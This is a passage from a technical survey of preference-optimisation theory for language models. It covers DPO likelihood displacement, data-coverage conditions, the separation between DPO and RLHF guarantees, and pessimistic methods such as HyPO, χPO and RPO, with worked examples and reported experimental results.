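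One proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected responses are no longer unlikely. This made the model slightly worse at first: it won 47% of comparisons against the usual pipeline when ChatGPT was the judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

Squeezing can't explain all displacement. In the experiment with OLMo-1B, "No" was already the most likely token, so squeezing would have raised its probability. The displacement there must come from the representations that tokens share, which Ren and Sutherland's framework includes as a separate factor. Their account is also a reason to sample both responses from the model itself, because it is less likely to assign low probability to its own samples. The refusal experiment used such samples and still produced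 severe displacement, because the two responses were so alike.

A third explanation for why preferred responses become less likely follows almost directly from the definition of KL divergence. If the reference policy produces exactly the distribution of preferred responses, then the average of log(π/π_ref) over those responses equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two policies differ. Any change to the policy therefore lowers their average log-probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes work that used this argument to conclude that DPO inevitably makes preferred responses less likely. Song and colleagues object to the premise, because it is more natural to assume that both responses in a pair come from the reference policy. The argument is most relevant when developers first fine-tune on the preferred responses, and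 even then it doesn't show which responses become more likely.

More recent papers disagree about how fundamental the flaw is. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes it to an unregulated gradient on rejected responses that already have low probability under the model, rather than to preference optimization itself. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that updates against rejected responses amplify errors fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, and proposes an optimiser that penalises this curvature.

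### When falling probabilities help

Song and colleagues argue that displacement can be desirable. If both responses in a pair are mediocre, the model should move probability to a better response outside the data. Their example has three responses with two features each: (1, 0) for y₁, (½, ½) for y₂ and (0, 1) for y₃. Each response's logit is a weighted sum of its features, and the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third.

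Suppose y₁ is the best response, but the data contain only comparisons between y₂ and y₃, and people prefer y₂. Fitting that preference requires more weight on the first feature, which y₁ has the most of. If training raises the log-odds of y₂ against y₃ by 2, the probabilities become 0.87 for y₁, 0.12 for y₂ and 0.02 for y₃. Both training responses have become less likely, and most of the probability is now on the best response, even though it was not in the data.

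As in the example with "Yes", "No" and "Never", three options lie along a line in the model's representation. People prefer the middle option to the one at one end, and training makes the option at the other end more likely. In Song and colleagues' example this helps because the true reward keeps rising along the line. If y₁ were a terrible answer, the same data would produce the same policy with the same loss.

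Displacement is therefore useful when the features through which the model generalises still track quality on responses that people didn't compare. This is less likely when the two responses in a pair differ only in ways that have little to do with the developer's aim. Two refusals may differ in tone or length, for example, and moving probability away from one of them can easily move it towards compliance. A refusal and a harmful answer differ in whether the model complies, which is what the developer wants to change. Consistent with this, Razin and colleagues found that such mixed pairs tended to have lower CHES scores than pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers. Useful and harmful displacement can produce the same DPO loss, so a developer has to sample from the trained policy and judge the responses.

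Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, warn against explaining a whole training run by the effect of one step. They collected the final model's answers to held-out prompts, then measured at earlier checkpoints whether each part of the DPO gradient, the push towards preferred responses and the push away from rejected ones, was moving the model towards those answers. On prompts like the training prompts, most of the movement towards the final answers came from the push towards preferred responses, and the push away from rejected responses did not clearly move the model either way. On related prompts from another dataset, the push away from rejected responses moved the model away from the final answers early in training but towards them later. Wang and colleagues suggest that this push may help DPO to generalise. The final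 answers may not be good ones, however, so this evidence doesn't show whether displacement was beneficial.

### What finite-sample guarantees promise

Positive results for finite data usually require favourable data or a modest goal. Many assume that the dataset covers the relevant responses, an assumption discussed in the next section. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) gives finite-sample guarantees for a version of IPO that must also satisfy constraints, such as a minimum level of safety, and removes the coverage requirement by collecting data online.

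*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies training when some preference labels are wrong. Its theorem covers DPO, IPO and similar losses after a limited number of gradient steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. The runaway reward gaps that Azar and colleagues describe don't arise in this setting, because training stops long before the loss approaches its minimum.

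In their model, the embeddings of the prompts form two clusters on a sphere in d dimensions. Each response is a single token, with one token correct for the first cluster and the other correct for the second. A share ε of the N training labels is flipped at random, and γ measures how tightly each cluster concentrates around its centre. The theorem assumes at least 25 samples, at least 64 dimensions and a suitable angle between the clusters. Then, with probability at least 1 − 4/N − 8/(N²d²), if

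ε ≤ 1/2 − O(((2 + γ)/γ) √(log N / N))

the share of new pairs that the model orders wrongly is at most

c exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

where c is a constant. With enough samples and well-separated data, even a noise rate close to one half does little damage. The result is sensitive to concentration, however. With 512 dimensions, the exponential factor is about 0.00004 at γ = 0.5 but 0.47 at γ = 0.125, which guarantees almost nothing. For less concentrated data, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. Raising the noise rate from 25% to 45% therefore multiplies it by 25.

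Im and Li tested the prediction by training Llama-3.1-8B to agree or disagree with statements expressing particular attitudes, flipping up to half the labels. They compared two topics, one where the model's embeddings of the two kinds of statement were far apart and one where they were close together. Accuracy held up at higher noise rates on the well-separated topic, whether they used DPO, IPO or a third loss. This fits the theory, though single-token answers to short statements are much simpler than the long responses in most preference data.

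The guarantee, like the accuracy bound of Wills and colleagues, covers only whether training raises the preferred response's odds against the rejected one, so the move from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.02, 0.78) counts as a success.

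## What must the data cover for offline training to work?

The DPO loss constrains only responses that appear in comparisons. To specify how much of the response space the comparisons must cover, theorists divide the probability of a response under a policy by its probability under the data distribution. In the original DPO recipe, the responses come from the reference policy, so this ratio is π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). A ratio of 1,000 means the policy is 1,000 times as likely to produce the response as the data distribution is.

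### Global, local and single-policy coverage

Song and colleagues discuss three coverage conditions, each of which limits the ratios for a different set of policies. Global coverage, the strongest, requires the ratios of every policy in the class to be at most some constant. Local coverage, or KL-ball coverage, requires this only of policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most a chosen amount. Single-policy coverage requires it only of the optimal policy π⋆.

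Suppose the reference policy answers A 50% of the time, B 49.9% and C 0.1%. The rewards are 0, 1 and 0, and β = 1. The optimal policy then answers A 26.9% of the time, B 73.0% and C 0.05%, and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.11.

| Condition | Policy with the largest ratio | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Always answers C | 1,000 |
| Local, KL at most 0.2 | Answers C 6.3% of the time | 63 |
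| Single-policy | The optimal policy, through answer B | 1.5 |

These constants limit how much a reward error can grow when the policy changes. If a policy's ratios never exceed C, its average squared reward error is at most C times the average over the data. Single-policy coverage limits the error only under π⋆, and a trained policy may be very different from π⋆. Some algorithms still work with only single-policy coverage because they are designed to be cautious, as the next section explains.

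### Average accuracy and rare responses

A reward estimate with a small average error can still be badly wrong on responses that appear rarely or never in the comparison data. Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, so that the optimal policy is the reference policy. Suppose also that the estimated reward is exact except on one rare response, for which it is too high. The table shows the optimal policy for the estimated reward when β = 1.

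| Frequency of the rare response in the data | Overestimate of its reward | Root-mean-square error | Probability after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 625 | 5 | 0.20 | 19% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.10 | 69% |
| 1 in 160,000 | 20 | 0.05 | 99.97% |

The average error halves with each row, but the policy moves further from the optimum. The squared error weights each response by its frequency, while the optimal policy multiplies that frequency by the exponential of the reward. Song and colleagues use this construction to prove that a DPO policy with a tiny average error can have an arbitrarily large forward KL divergence from the reference.

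More data would eventually correct the error, but annotators would have to read about 160,000 responses to one prompt to see the response in the last row once, and typical datasets contain two responses per prompt.

### The separation between DPO and RLHF

Song and colleagues ask what each method guarantees if its reward is accurate on average. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the true reward r⋆ is bounded, and that the responses come from the reference policy. Write r̂ for the learned reward, which for DPO is the implicit reward plus a constant for each prompt. The accuracy assumption is

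E[(r̂(x, y) − r⋆(x, y))²] ≤ ε, averaging over responses from the reference policy

This assumption favors DPO in one respect, because comparisons cannot determine the constants. But the equivalence of DPO and RLHF requires a much stronger assumption, that the reward gap is correct for every response, however rare. Song and colleagues argue that supervised learning cannot guarantee this accuracy in general.

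Their negative result uses three responses. The reference policy gives y₃ probability zero, so the optimal policy does too. Now take the policy

π(y₁) = π⋆(y₁) exp(−√ε/β), π(y₂) = π⋆(y₂) exp(−√ε/β)

and give y₃ the remaining probability. The learned rewards of y₁ and y₂ are both too low by √ε, so the average squared error is exactly ε and the policy satisfies the assumption. With ε = 0.01, y₃ receives 9.5% of the probability if β = 1 and 63% if β = 0.1. Any positive probability on y₃ makes the reverse KL divergence infinite, so the policy's score on the RLHF objective is minus infinity. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO. Local coverage doesn't help, because this policy lies outside every KL ball.

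The positive result for DPO relies on global coverage. A DPO policy π is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, so π⋆ cannot beat it on the objective that uses r̂. Any advantage of π⋆ on the true objective J must therefore come from errors in the reward:

J(π⋆) − J(π) ≤ E[r⋆ − r̂ under π⋆] − E[r⋆ − r̂ under π]

The accuracy assumption bounds the average error under the reference policy, and global coverage turns this into bounds on the average errors under π⋆ and π. Song and colleagues obtain a loss of order C_glo√ε, where C_glo is the global coverage constant. Bounding the two averages separately gives 2√(C_glo ε), which is smaller when C_glo is large.

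For RLHF, they assume in addition that the reward model's scores always lie between −R′ and R′. Keeping the reference policy would incur no KL penalty and would forgo at most 2R′ in estimated reward. The optimum therefore never pays a penalty above 2R′, which means that

KL(π_RLHF ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β

The rest of the proof is the same as for DPO, but coverage only has to hold within this KL ball. The ball also contains π⋆ if the true reward obeys the same limits. The loss is of order C_loc√ε, where C_loc is the coverage constant for the ball. Since C_loc is never larger than C_glo, the guarantee for RLHF is at least as good as the one for DPO and may be much better. Song and colleagues conjecture that single-policy coverage would not be enough for RLHF with a KL penalty.

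Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give a requirement for DPO that seems milder. They require only that an unlimited dataset include every response the optimal policy can produce. The three-response example meets this requirement, since π⋆ never produces y₃. The two analyses disagree because Xiong and colleagues consider only policies that can produce the same responses as π⋆, an assumption that excludes the bad policy.

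### Would DPO actually produce the bad policy?

The negative result shows that average accuracy does not rule out a terrible policy, but it leaves open whether DPO would find one. Gopalan and colleagues say it is unclear whether DPO could output the reward in the example.

The bad policy minimises the DPO loss even with unlimited data, because its implicit rewards for y₁ and y₂ are too low by the same amount, which leaves the gap between them exactly right. But training starts from the reference policy, which gives the three responses probabilities of 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001. If each response has its own logit, a gradient step on a comparison of y₁ and y₂ raises one of their logits, lowers the other by the same amount and leaves y₃'s unchanged. From this starting point, plain gradient descent can only make y₃ less likely, so in this simplest case DPO would not end up at the bad policy.

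Training a real network on some responses also changes the probabilities of others, which can help or hurt, as in the previous section's example with "Yes", "No" and "Never". Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses, each with a reward that was a weighted sum of 16 features, and used comparisons of only the first 50. Both DPO and an online method raised the probability of the best response, even though it was not among those 50.

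They also simulated 500 responses that shared no features, with comparisons covering only half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, although the data didn't indicate whether those responses were good. Gradient descent with separate logits could not have done this from a uniform start, because it preserves the sum of the compared responses' logits and so cannot reduce their combined weight. The starting policy or some detail of the optimiser probably explains the increase. The experiment supports the view that DPO leaves unseen responses uncontrolled, but it does not show that DPO systematically favours them.

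### A bounded reward and an exact optimiser

Part of RLHF's advantage comes from assuming that its reward model's scores are bounded, an assumption not made for DPO's implicit reward. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would also fail in the three-response example if its reward model could give y₃ an unlimited score. They justify the different treatment on the grounds that developers often clip or normalise the scores used to train the policy, while DPO's implicit reward has no comparable natural limit.

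This defence is reasonable, but it changes how the theorem compares the two methods, because the guarantee does not require a separate reward model. Song and colleagues prove that DPO gets the same guarantee if it is restricted to policies with a KL divergence of at most 2R′/β. The offline loss cannot enforce that restriction because it uses no samples from the policy.

The theorem also assumes that RLHF reaches the exact maximum of its objective. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show that this can be a strong assumption. They study REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that PPO builds on, and define response coverage as the expected number of samples needed to get a best response. In their example, which has one prompt, the starting model needs at most six samples on average.

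Even with exact gradients and a separate logit for each response, REINFORCE can first make the best response exponentially rarer while the average reward rises. The gradient then almost vanishes, and training needs exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy takes effect only after the best response has become very rare. Repeatedly resetting the reference to the latest policy avoids the problem in the variants that Huang and colleagues analyse. The result concerns a constructed problem rather than PPO on a language model, but it shows that a guarantee about the optimal policy doesn't ensure that training will reach it in a practical number of steps.

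### How large the constants are

A softmax never gives a response zero probability, so the KL divergence that is infinite in the counterexample is finite for a real language model. The coverage constants are all finite too, but they may still be enormous. There are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses, so at least one must have a reference probability of 10⁻⁴⁷ or less. If the policy class includes a policy that always gives that response, the global constant is at least 10⁴⁷.

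Local coverage barely improves on this. A policy can give such a response a probability of 0.2% and stay within a KL divergence of about 0.2, which makes the local constant about 2 × 10⁴⁴. Song and colleagues recognise that a small KL divergence permits exponentially large ratios, so they assume that the local constant is reasonably small. For a flexible language model, that assumption is hardly more plausible than global coverage.

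The assumption is stronger than the proof requires. The proof uses the ratios of only two policies, π⋆ and the RLHF optimum, and bounded rewards already limit both policies' ratios. Rewards between −R′ and R′ cannot raise any response's probability by more than a factor of exp(2R′/β). In the example with answers A, B and C, taking R′ = 1 and β = 1 gives a KL limit of 2. The local constant for that KL ball is 386, but the reward bound limits the ratios to exp(2) ≈ 7.4.

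Even this better constant is useful only when β is fairly large. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and we want to guarantee a loss below 0.1. At β = 1, the bound 2√(Cε) requires a root-mean-square reward error below about 0.02. At β = 0.1, the error must be below about 0.000002, which is too small to achieve with any preference dataset. The theorem therefore gives a reason why RLHF can be safer than DPO, but no useful estimate of how well either will perform when β is this small.

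A cleverer offline method could not remove the dependence on coverage in the worst case. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove this for any method that learns from n comparisons of responses sampled from the reference policy. They construct a set of nearly uniform target policies over d responses and a reference policy that rarely produces some of those responses. For some target, the expected KL divergence between the target and the learned policy is at least a constant times

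min(C/n, 1/d²)

where C is a coverage constant. Once n is large enough for the first term to be the smaller one, a reference policy with ten times the constant requires ten times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

Kim and colleagues define C by features instead of probabilities. One policy covers another with constant C if its responses vary at least 1/C times as much as the other's in every direction of feature space. This constant never exceeds the largest probability ratio and can be much smaller. In the earlier example, three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the data contain only the last two in equal numbers. The first response has an infinite probability ratio, but the feature constant is at most 4 for any policy, because comparing the two observed responses is enough to learn how reward changes along the line through all three.

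Feature coverage explains how DPO can improve on its data, as it did in the simulation with 16 features. In a network with shared features, DPO can make a good response more likely even if the dataset doesn't cover it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that DPO has no mechanism for this, which is too strong, although the loss does lack an explicit gradient signal for such a response. No dataset covers more than a tiny fraction of the possible answers to nearly any prompt. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) concludes from a small example that developers should not apply DPO when the data cover the set of answers poorly, which, taken literally, would rule out DPO for nearly every prompt.

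Feature coverage helps only if the reward is a function of those features. A network that cannot represent the true reward may fail even with excellent coverage. Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which DPO lowers the average reward despite unlimited data. The reference policy is uniform over three responses, and the global constant is only 3. This doesn't contradict the sufficiency theorem, because the theorem's accuracy assumption fails here. A later section explains the example.

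### HyPO: adding an online KL penalty to DPO

The analysis suggests a remedy: keep the DPO loss on the comparisons, but measure the KL divergence on the policy's own responses. Song and colleagues call this hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It minimises

DPO loss + λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where λ sets the strength of the additional penalty. At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of comparisons and samples new responses from the current policy. It then lowers the probability of sampled responses that have become too likely relative to the reference. Nobody has to label these samples, so HyPO needs neither a reward model nor a critic.

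Song and colleagues tested it with Pythia models on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. GPT-4 judged 600 summaries per model, and the figures are averages over three training runs.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 45 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69 |
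| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49 |

The reduction in KL divergence is large compared with the variation between runs. The improvement in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where the standard deviation was about 2.5 percentage points for each method. When Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five epochs instead of one, HyPO also kept the model closer to the reference than DPO did.

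They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat, updating only its last four layers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark, the length-controlled win rate was 26.0% for the original model, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, the average score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 after DPO, but only to 8.09 after HyPO. HyPO also used a length penalty in this experiment, so the online KL term may not explain all of its advantage over DPO.

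Sampling makes HyPO slower to train: it took four to five hours instead of one to two for summarisation, and 18 hours instead of three for chat. Its win rate on summarisation was also below published results for PPO. Song and colleagues infer that their theory may not explain every benefit of online RLHF, and suggest that an explicit reward model might generalise better. A later section examines evidence that KL regularisation explains only part of the online advantage.

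### Attempts to measure coverage

Nobody can compute the exact constants for a realistic language model from a preference dataset. The global constant depends on the least likely of a huge number of responses, and the single-policy constant depends on an unknown optimal policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the second point about offline reinforcement learning generally, and recommends substitutes such as estimated probability ratios and effective sample sizes.

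The ratios are easy to compute on a trained model's own responses, because both the trained model and the reference model give each response a probability. The average log-ratio over these responses is the reverse KL divergence, so some response must have a log-ratio at least that large. In the summarisation experiment, DPO's KL divergence of 69 implies that the larger model made some summary at least 10³⁰ times as likely as the reference did. For HyPO, the lower bound is about 10²¹. These bounds apply only to the two trained models, and they don't measure the quality of the summaries.

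Such numbers are less strange given the length of the summaries, which had at most 53 tokens. Making each of 53 tokens 3.7 times as likely multiplies the probability of the whole summary by about 10³⁰. A measure based on the largest probability ratio for a complete response therefore tends to grow very large as responses get longer, even when each token's probability changes moderately.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a less extreme measure. Their coverage profile is the probability that a response from a target distribution has a ratio of at least N:

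Cov_N = P(π_target(y|x) / π_model(y|x) ≥ N), for responses y from the target

Suppose a target policy gives 1% of its probability to a response that the model produces once in 50 billion samples, and otherwise resembles the model. The largest ratio is 500 million, but the coverage profile at N = 1,000 is only 1% because the model covers the other 99% of the target's responses well.

The profile cannot be measured directly on ordinary text either, because the target's probabilities are unknown. Chen and colleagues measured it in models trained on a graph-reasoning task, using the data distribution as the target. KL divergence from the data distribution fell steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage was also a better predictor than KL divergence of whether the model would produce a correct answer in N attempts. The final KL divergence grew in proportion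 to problem length, but the final coverage profile did not.

For ordinary data, Chen and colleagues propose comparing several versions of a model with one another. For each version, they count how often each of the others gives a held-out response at least N times the probability that it does. They then choose the version whose highest count is lowest. They prove that this procedure finds a version with nearly the best coverage available, and in the graph task it chose better versions than KL divergence did. However, it only ranks versions and doesn't provide the constant that the DPO and RLHF theorems require.

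Measuring coverage of whole responses may also be unnecessarily strict, because two proofs can reach the same answer in different words. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring coverage of final answers instead when only the answer matters. Where software can check an answer, developers can estimate the response coverage that Huang and colleagues define by counting how many samples the model needs to get one right. Software can't check open-ended responses this way, and the closest measurement described so far is the connectivity degree that Pukdee and colleagues computed for public preference datasets.

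## Can an algorithm make up for missing data?

An algorithm cannot determine from a fixed dataset whether a response unlike any in the dataset is good, but it can avoid favoring such responses. If people can judge new responses, the algorithm can also choose which comparisons to request. Either approach must be both statistically efficient, meaning that it needs few comparisons, and computationally tractable, meaning that it can be run on a language model in practice.

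### How a greedy policy fails

A greedy policy always gives the response with the highest fitted reward. Zhu and colleagues prove that this policy can fail no matter how many comparisons the dataset contains. In their example, two features determine the rewards of four responses. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between responses A and B, and one is between B and C.

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if B beats C |
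|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

C is better than B, but B still has a 27% chance of winning their only comparison. If B wins, the fit gives the first feature a large positive weight, which would be infinite without the assumed limit on the size of the weights. The last column shows the result for large n. The greedy policy chooses A, whose reward is 1.0 lower than that of D, the best response. More comparisons of A and B cannot correct this, because both have the same value for the first feature.

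The remedy is pessimism. Zhu and colleagues take all the weights θ that lie close enough to the fitted weights θ̂, so that this set contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. They then judge each policy by the lowest advantage over a baseline that any weights in the set would give it:

pessimistic value = (φ_π − v) · θ̂ − f × ‖φ_π − v‖_(Σ + λI)⁻¹

Here φ_π is the policy's average feature vector, v is the baseline's, and f is the radius of the set. Σ is the matrix from the earlier estimation bound, so the penalty is large in directions of feature space that the comparisons rarely cover.

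With C as the baseline, C's pessimistic value is exactly zero. If the set contains the true weights, A's pessimistic value is at most its true advantage of −0.9, so the pessimistic policy never answers A. D differs from C only in the second feature, which almost every comparison measures. D's penalty therefore shrinks like 1/√n, and with enough data the policy answers D even though nobody has judged it.

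For any target policy π†, the pessimistic policy π̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π†) − J(π̂) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²) × ‖φ_π† − v‖_(Σ + λI)⁻¹

where J is the average true reward, with no KL penalty, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the estimation bound. The data need to cover only the target policy. To see why, note that π̂ has at least as high a pessimistic value as π†, and its true value is at least its pessimistic value. The loss therefore cannot exceed the gap between the target's own true and pessimistic values, and errors about other policies drop out. A matching lower bound shows that, for problems with a given level of coverage, no method can improve on the dependence on d and n by more than a constant factor.

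The baseline is necessary because comparisons provide information only about differences in reward. If the first feature were 1 for every response, it would cancel out of every comparison, so the data could not determine its weight. This uncertainty is harmless, but without a baseline it would greatly increase the penalty. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline.

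Zhu and colleagues tested the four-response example in simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeated 100 times for each sample size. The pessimistic policy's loss shrank towards zero, but the greedy policy's did not. They did not test a language model. Their theorem concerns an exactly greedy policy, whereas RLHF has a KL penalty. They suggest this penalty may serve a similar purpose to pessimism.

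### General reward models

When the reward is not linear in the weights, the estimation bound of Zhu and colleagues has an extra term for the reward's curvature, and that term does not vanish with more data. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends the guarantee to general classes of reward functions, including neural networks. The earlier result is the special case where rewards are linear and people compare whole trajectories.

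Their approach keeps every reward function that explains the comparisons almost as well as the best one, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set. When the reward functions are neural networks, a developer would have to search the set for the network that rates a given policy lowest, and repeat the search after every change to the policy. The method is statistically efficient but computationally intractable, and it has not been tested on language models.

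### χPO and the chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, obtain pessimism by changing the penalty. They measure how well the reference policy covers a policy π by the average probability ratio

C_π = E[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], averaging over π's own responses

If the learned reward gaps have a root-mean-square error of ε on pairs from the reference policy, their average error for π is at most about ε√C_π. A penalty on C_π therefore reflects how unreliable the reward model is for π. The chi-squared divergence is such a penalty because it equals (C_π − 1)/2.

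KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio instead, so it can stay small even when some ratios are very large. Suppose a policy gives 10% of its probability to one response and otherwise follows the reference. If the reference gives that response a probability of 1%, the KL divergence is 0.14 and C_π is 1.8. If the reference gives it a probability of one in a million, the KL divergence is only 1.06, but C_π is about 10,000.

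The method, χPO, repeats the DPO derivation with the new penalty. Write z for π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and suppose the penalty is β times the average of some convex function f(z) over the reference policy's responses. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

r(x, y) = β f′(z) + a constant for each prompt

For KL divergence, f(z) = z log z and f′(z) = log z + 1, which leads to DPO. For chi-squared divergence, f(z) = ½(z − 1)² and f′(z) = z − 1. Chi-squared divergence alone would not work, because its optimum can give a response a probability of exactly zero, where the equation no longer holds. Huang and colleagues therefore add the two penalties together, which gives f′(z) = z + log z. The logarithm falls without limit as z approaches zero, so every probability stays positive. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry model as before, leaving

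χPO loss = −E[log σ(βφ(z_w) − βφ(z_l))], where φ(z) = z + log z

Here z_w and z_l are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. DPO uses φ(z) = log z, so the change takes one line of code. Huang and colleagues also clip the difference inside σ to a fixed range.

The previous section's example shows the effect. All responses are equally good, but the estimated reward of one rare response is too high, and β = 1.

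| Frequency of the rare response | Overestimate of its reward | Probability with the KL penalty | Probability with the χPO penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 625 | 5 | 19% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 69% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 160,000 | 20 | 99.97% | 0.01% |

When rewards lie between 0 and R, the χPO optimum increases a response's probability by at most a factor of order 1 + R/β, instead of exp(R/β).

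Raising β in DPO does not always make up for its weaker penalty than χPO's at the same β. Huang and colleagues show this with a constructed problem. On one prompt, the reference policy gives a safe response with reward ½ half the time. It also has two rare responses, each with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the dataset. One rare response has reward 1 and the other 0, and the two candidate reward functions disagree only about which is which. For large n, about 14% of datasets contain neither rare response, so the data cannot distinguish the candidates. If DPO then fits the wrong candidate and β is at most 1/(2 log n), it gives the response with reward 0 a probability of about one half or more.

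A larger β avoids this, but the problem has another prompt on which the safe response is only slightly better than the alternatives, and a larger β keeps DPO from fully using that advantage. So on these datasets, DPO with any β loses at least a constant divided by log n compared with always giving the safe response. For χPO the loss is of order 1/√n, which shrinks far faster than 1/log n, because halving 1/log n requires squaring the number of comparisons. The argument assumes that the fit resolves the tie in the worst way.

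### What the χPO guarantee requires

The main theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and R, and that both responses in each pair are independent draws from the reference policy. The policy class must contain the exact optimum of the χPO objective, and differences in implicit reward within the class must be at most V. For a finite class Π and any target policy π†, a suitable β then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

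J(π†) − J(π̂) ≤ V exp(2R) √(C_π† log(|Π|/δ) / n)

The bound depends only on the target policy's coverage, C_π†, because the penalty limits the error from the learned policy's coverage. The reward model may overrate the learned policy by about ε√C, where C is that policy's coverage, but the penalty subtracts an amount proportional to βC. Since C grows faster than √C, the difference is at most of order ε²/β. A KL penalty does not guarantee such a limit. The penalty also adds an error of order βC_π†, so β must balance the two terms. Nobody knows how to choose the ideal β from the data. If β is chosen without regard to π†, the bound is proportional to C_π† instead of its square root.

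The theorem is better at showing how the need for data scales than at predicting results. A model with a billion 16-bit weights could represent up to 2^(16 billion) policies, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion. Taken literally, the bound is uninformative for such a model until the dataset contains more than about 11 billion comparisons. The factor exp(2R) raises this requirement further, and Huang and colleagues attribute it to the Bradley–Terry model itself.

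The guarantee also depends on there being a single reward. For the Nash objective described earlier, Huang and colleagues prove that covering the equilibrium policy is not enough for such a guarantee. They construct two problems in which the reference covers an equilibrium policy to within a factor of 2, yet every algorithm stays a fixed distance from equilibrium on at least one of them, however much data it has. An equilibrium policy must perform well against every opponent, including opponents whose responses the data do not cover. An iterative version of χPO still has a guarantee if, for every policy, the data cover a nearly best opponent.

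Huang and colleagues tested χPO on the TL;DR summarisation data with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used GPT-4o to compare the model's summaries with a baseline's, and averaged the results over three training runs.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
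| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, which is a standard setting for DPO, the difference is not significant. χPO's advantage is that it remains usable when β is too low or training goes on too long. A developer who tunes DPO well would gain little from χPO, at least in this experiment.

### The supervised loss as a regulariser

A common way to stabilise DPO is to add a supervised loss that raises the probability of the preferred responses. In the refusal experiment described earlier, such a loss prevented the drop in refusals. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive it from pessimism. They start from a contest in which the policy maximises, and an adversary who chooses the reward r minimises,

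η (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, y′)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + reward-model loss of r

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a baseline such as the preferred responses, and η sets the adversary's strength. The adversary looks for a reward that fits the comparisons but rates the policy's responses poorly against the baseline's. Responses that the data leave uncertain are the easiest to mark down.

As it stands, this contest is hard to solve for a language model. Liu and colleagues simplify it by letting the adversary move first. The best policy against a given reward is then the familiar KL-regularised optimum, whose value is β log Z(x). The terms multiplied by η become the average of β log Z(x) − r(x, y′), which equals −β log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)) by the formula that produced DPO. The reference probability does not depend on π, so it drops out, and the result is

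RPO loss = DPO loss − ηβ E[log π(y′|x)]

The method, called regularized preference optimization (RPO), adds an ordinary supervised loss to the DPO loss and is as tractable as DPO. In Xu and colleagues' example, where y₁ beats y₂ and DPO leaves the probability of the unseen y₃ undetermined, the supervised term pushes the probability of y₁ towards 100% and therefore that of y₃ towards zero. The supervised term can change the direction of the overall update, whereas β only scales the DPO gradient of each comparison.

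For the original contest, Liu and colleagues prove that the learned policy's shortfall relative to a target policy shrinks like 1/√n. They assume that rewards are bounded, the reward class contains the true reward, and the data cover the target. The guarantee carries over to the RPO loss only if the order of play doesn't matter, which requires a condition close to convexity. Roughly, the reward class must contain the weighted averages of any two of its members. Linear rewards allow this, but a neural network of fixed size generally cannot represent the average of two others.

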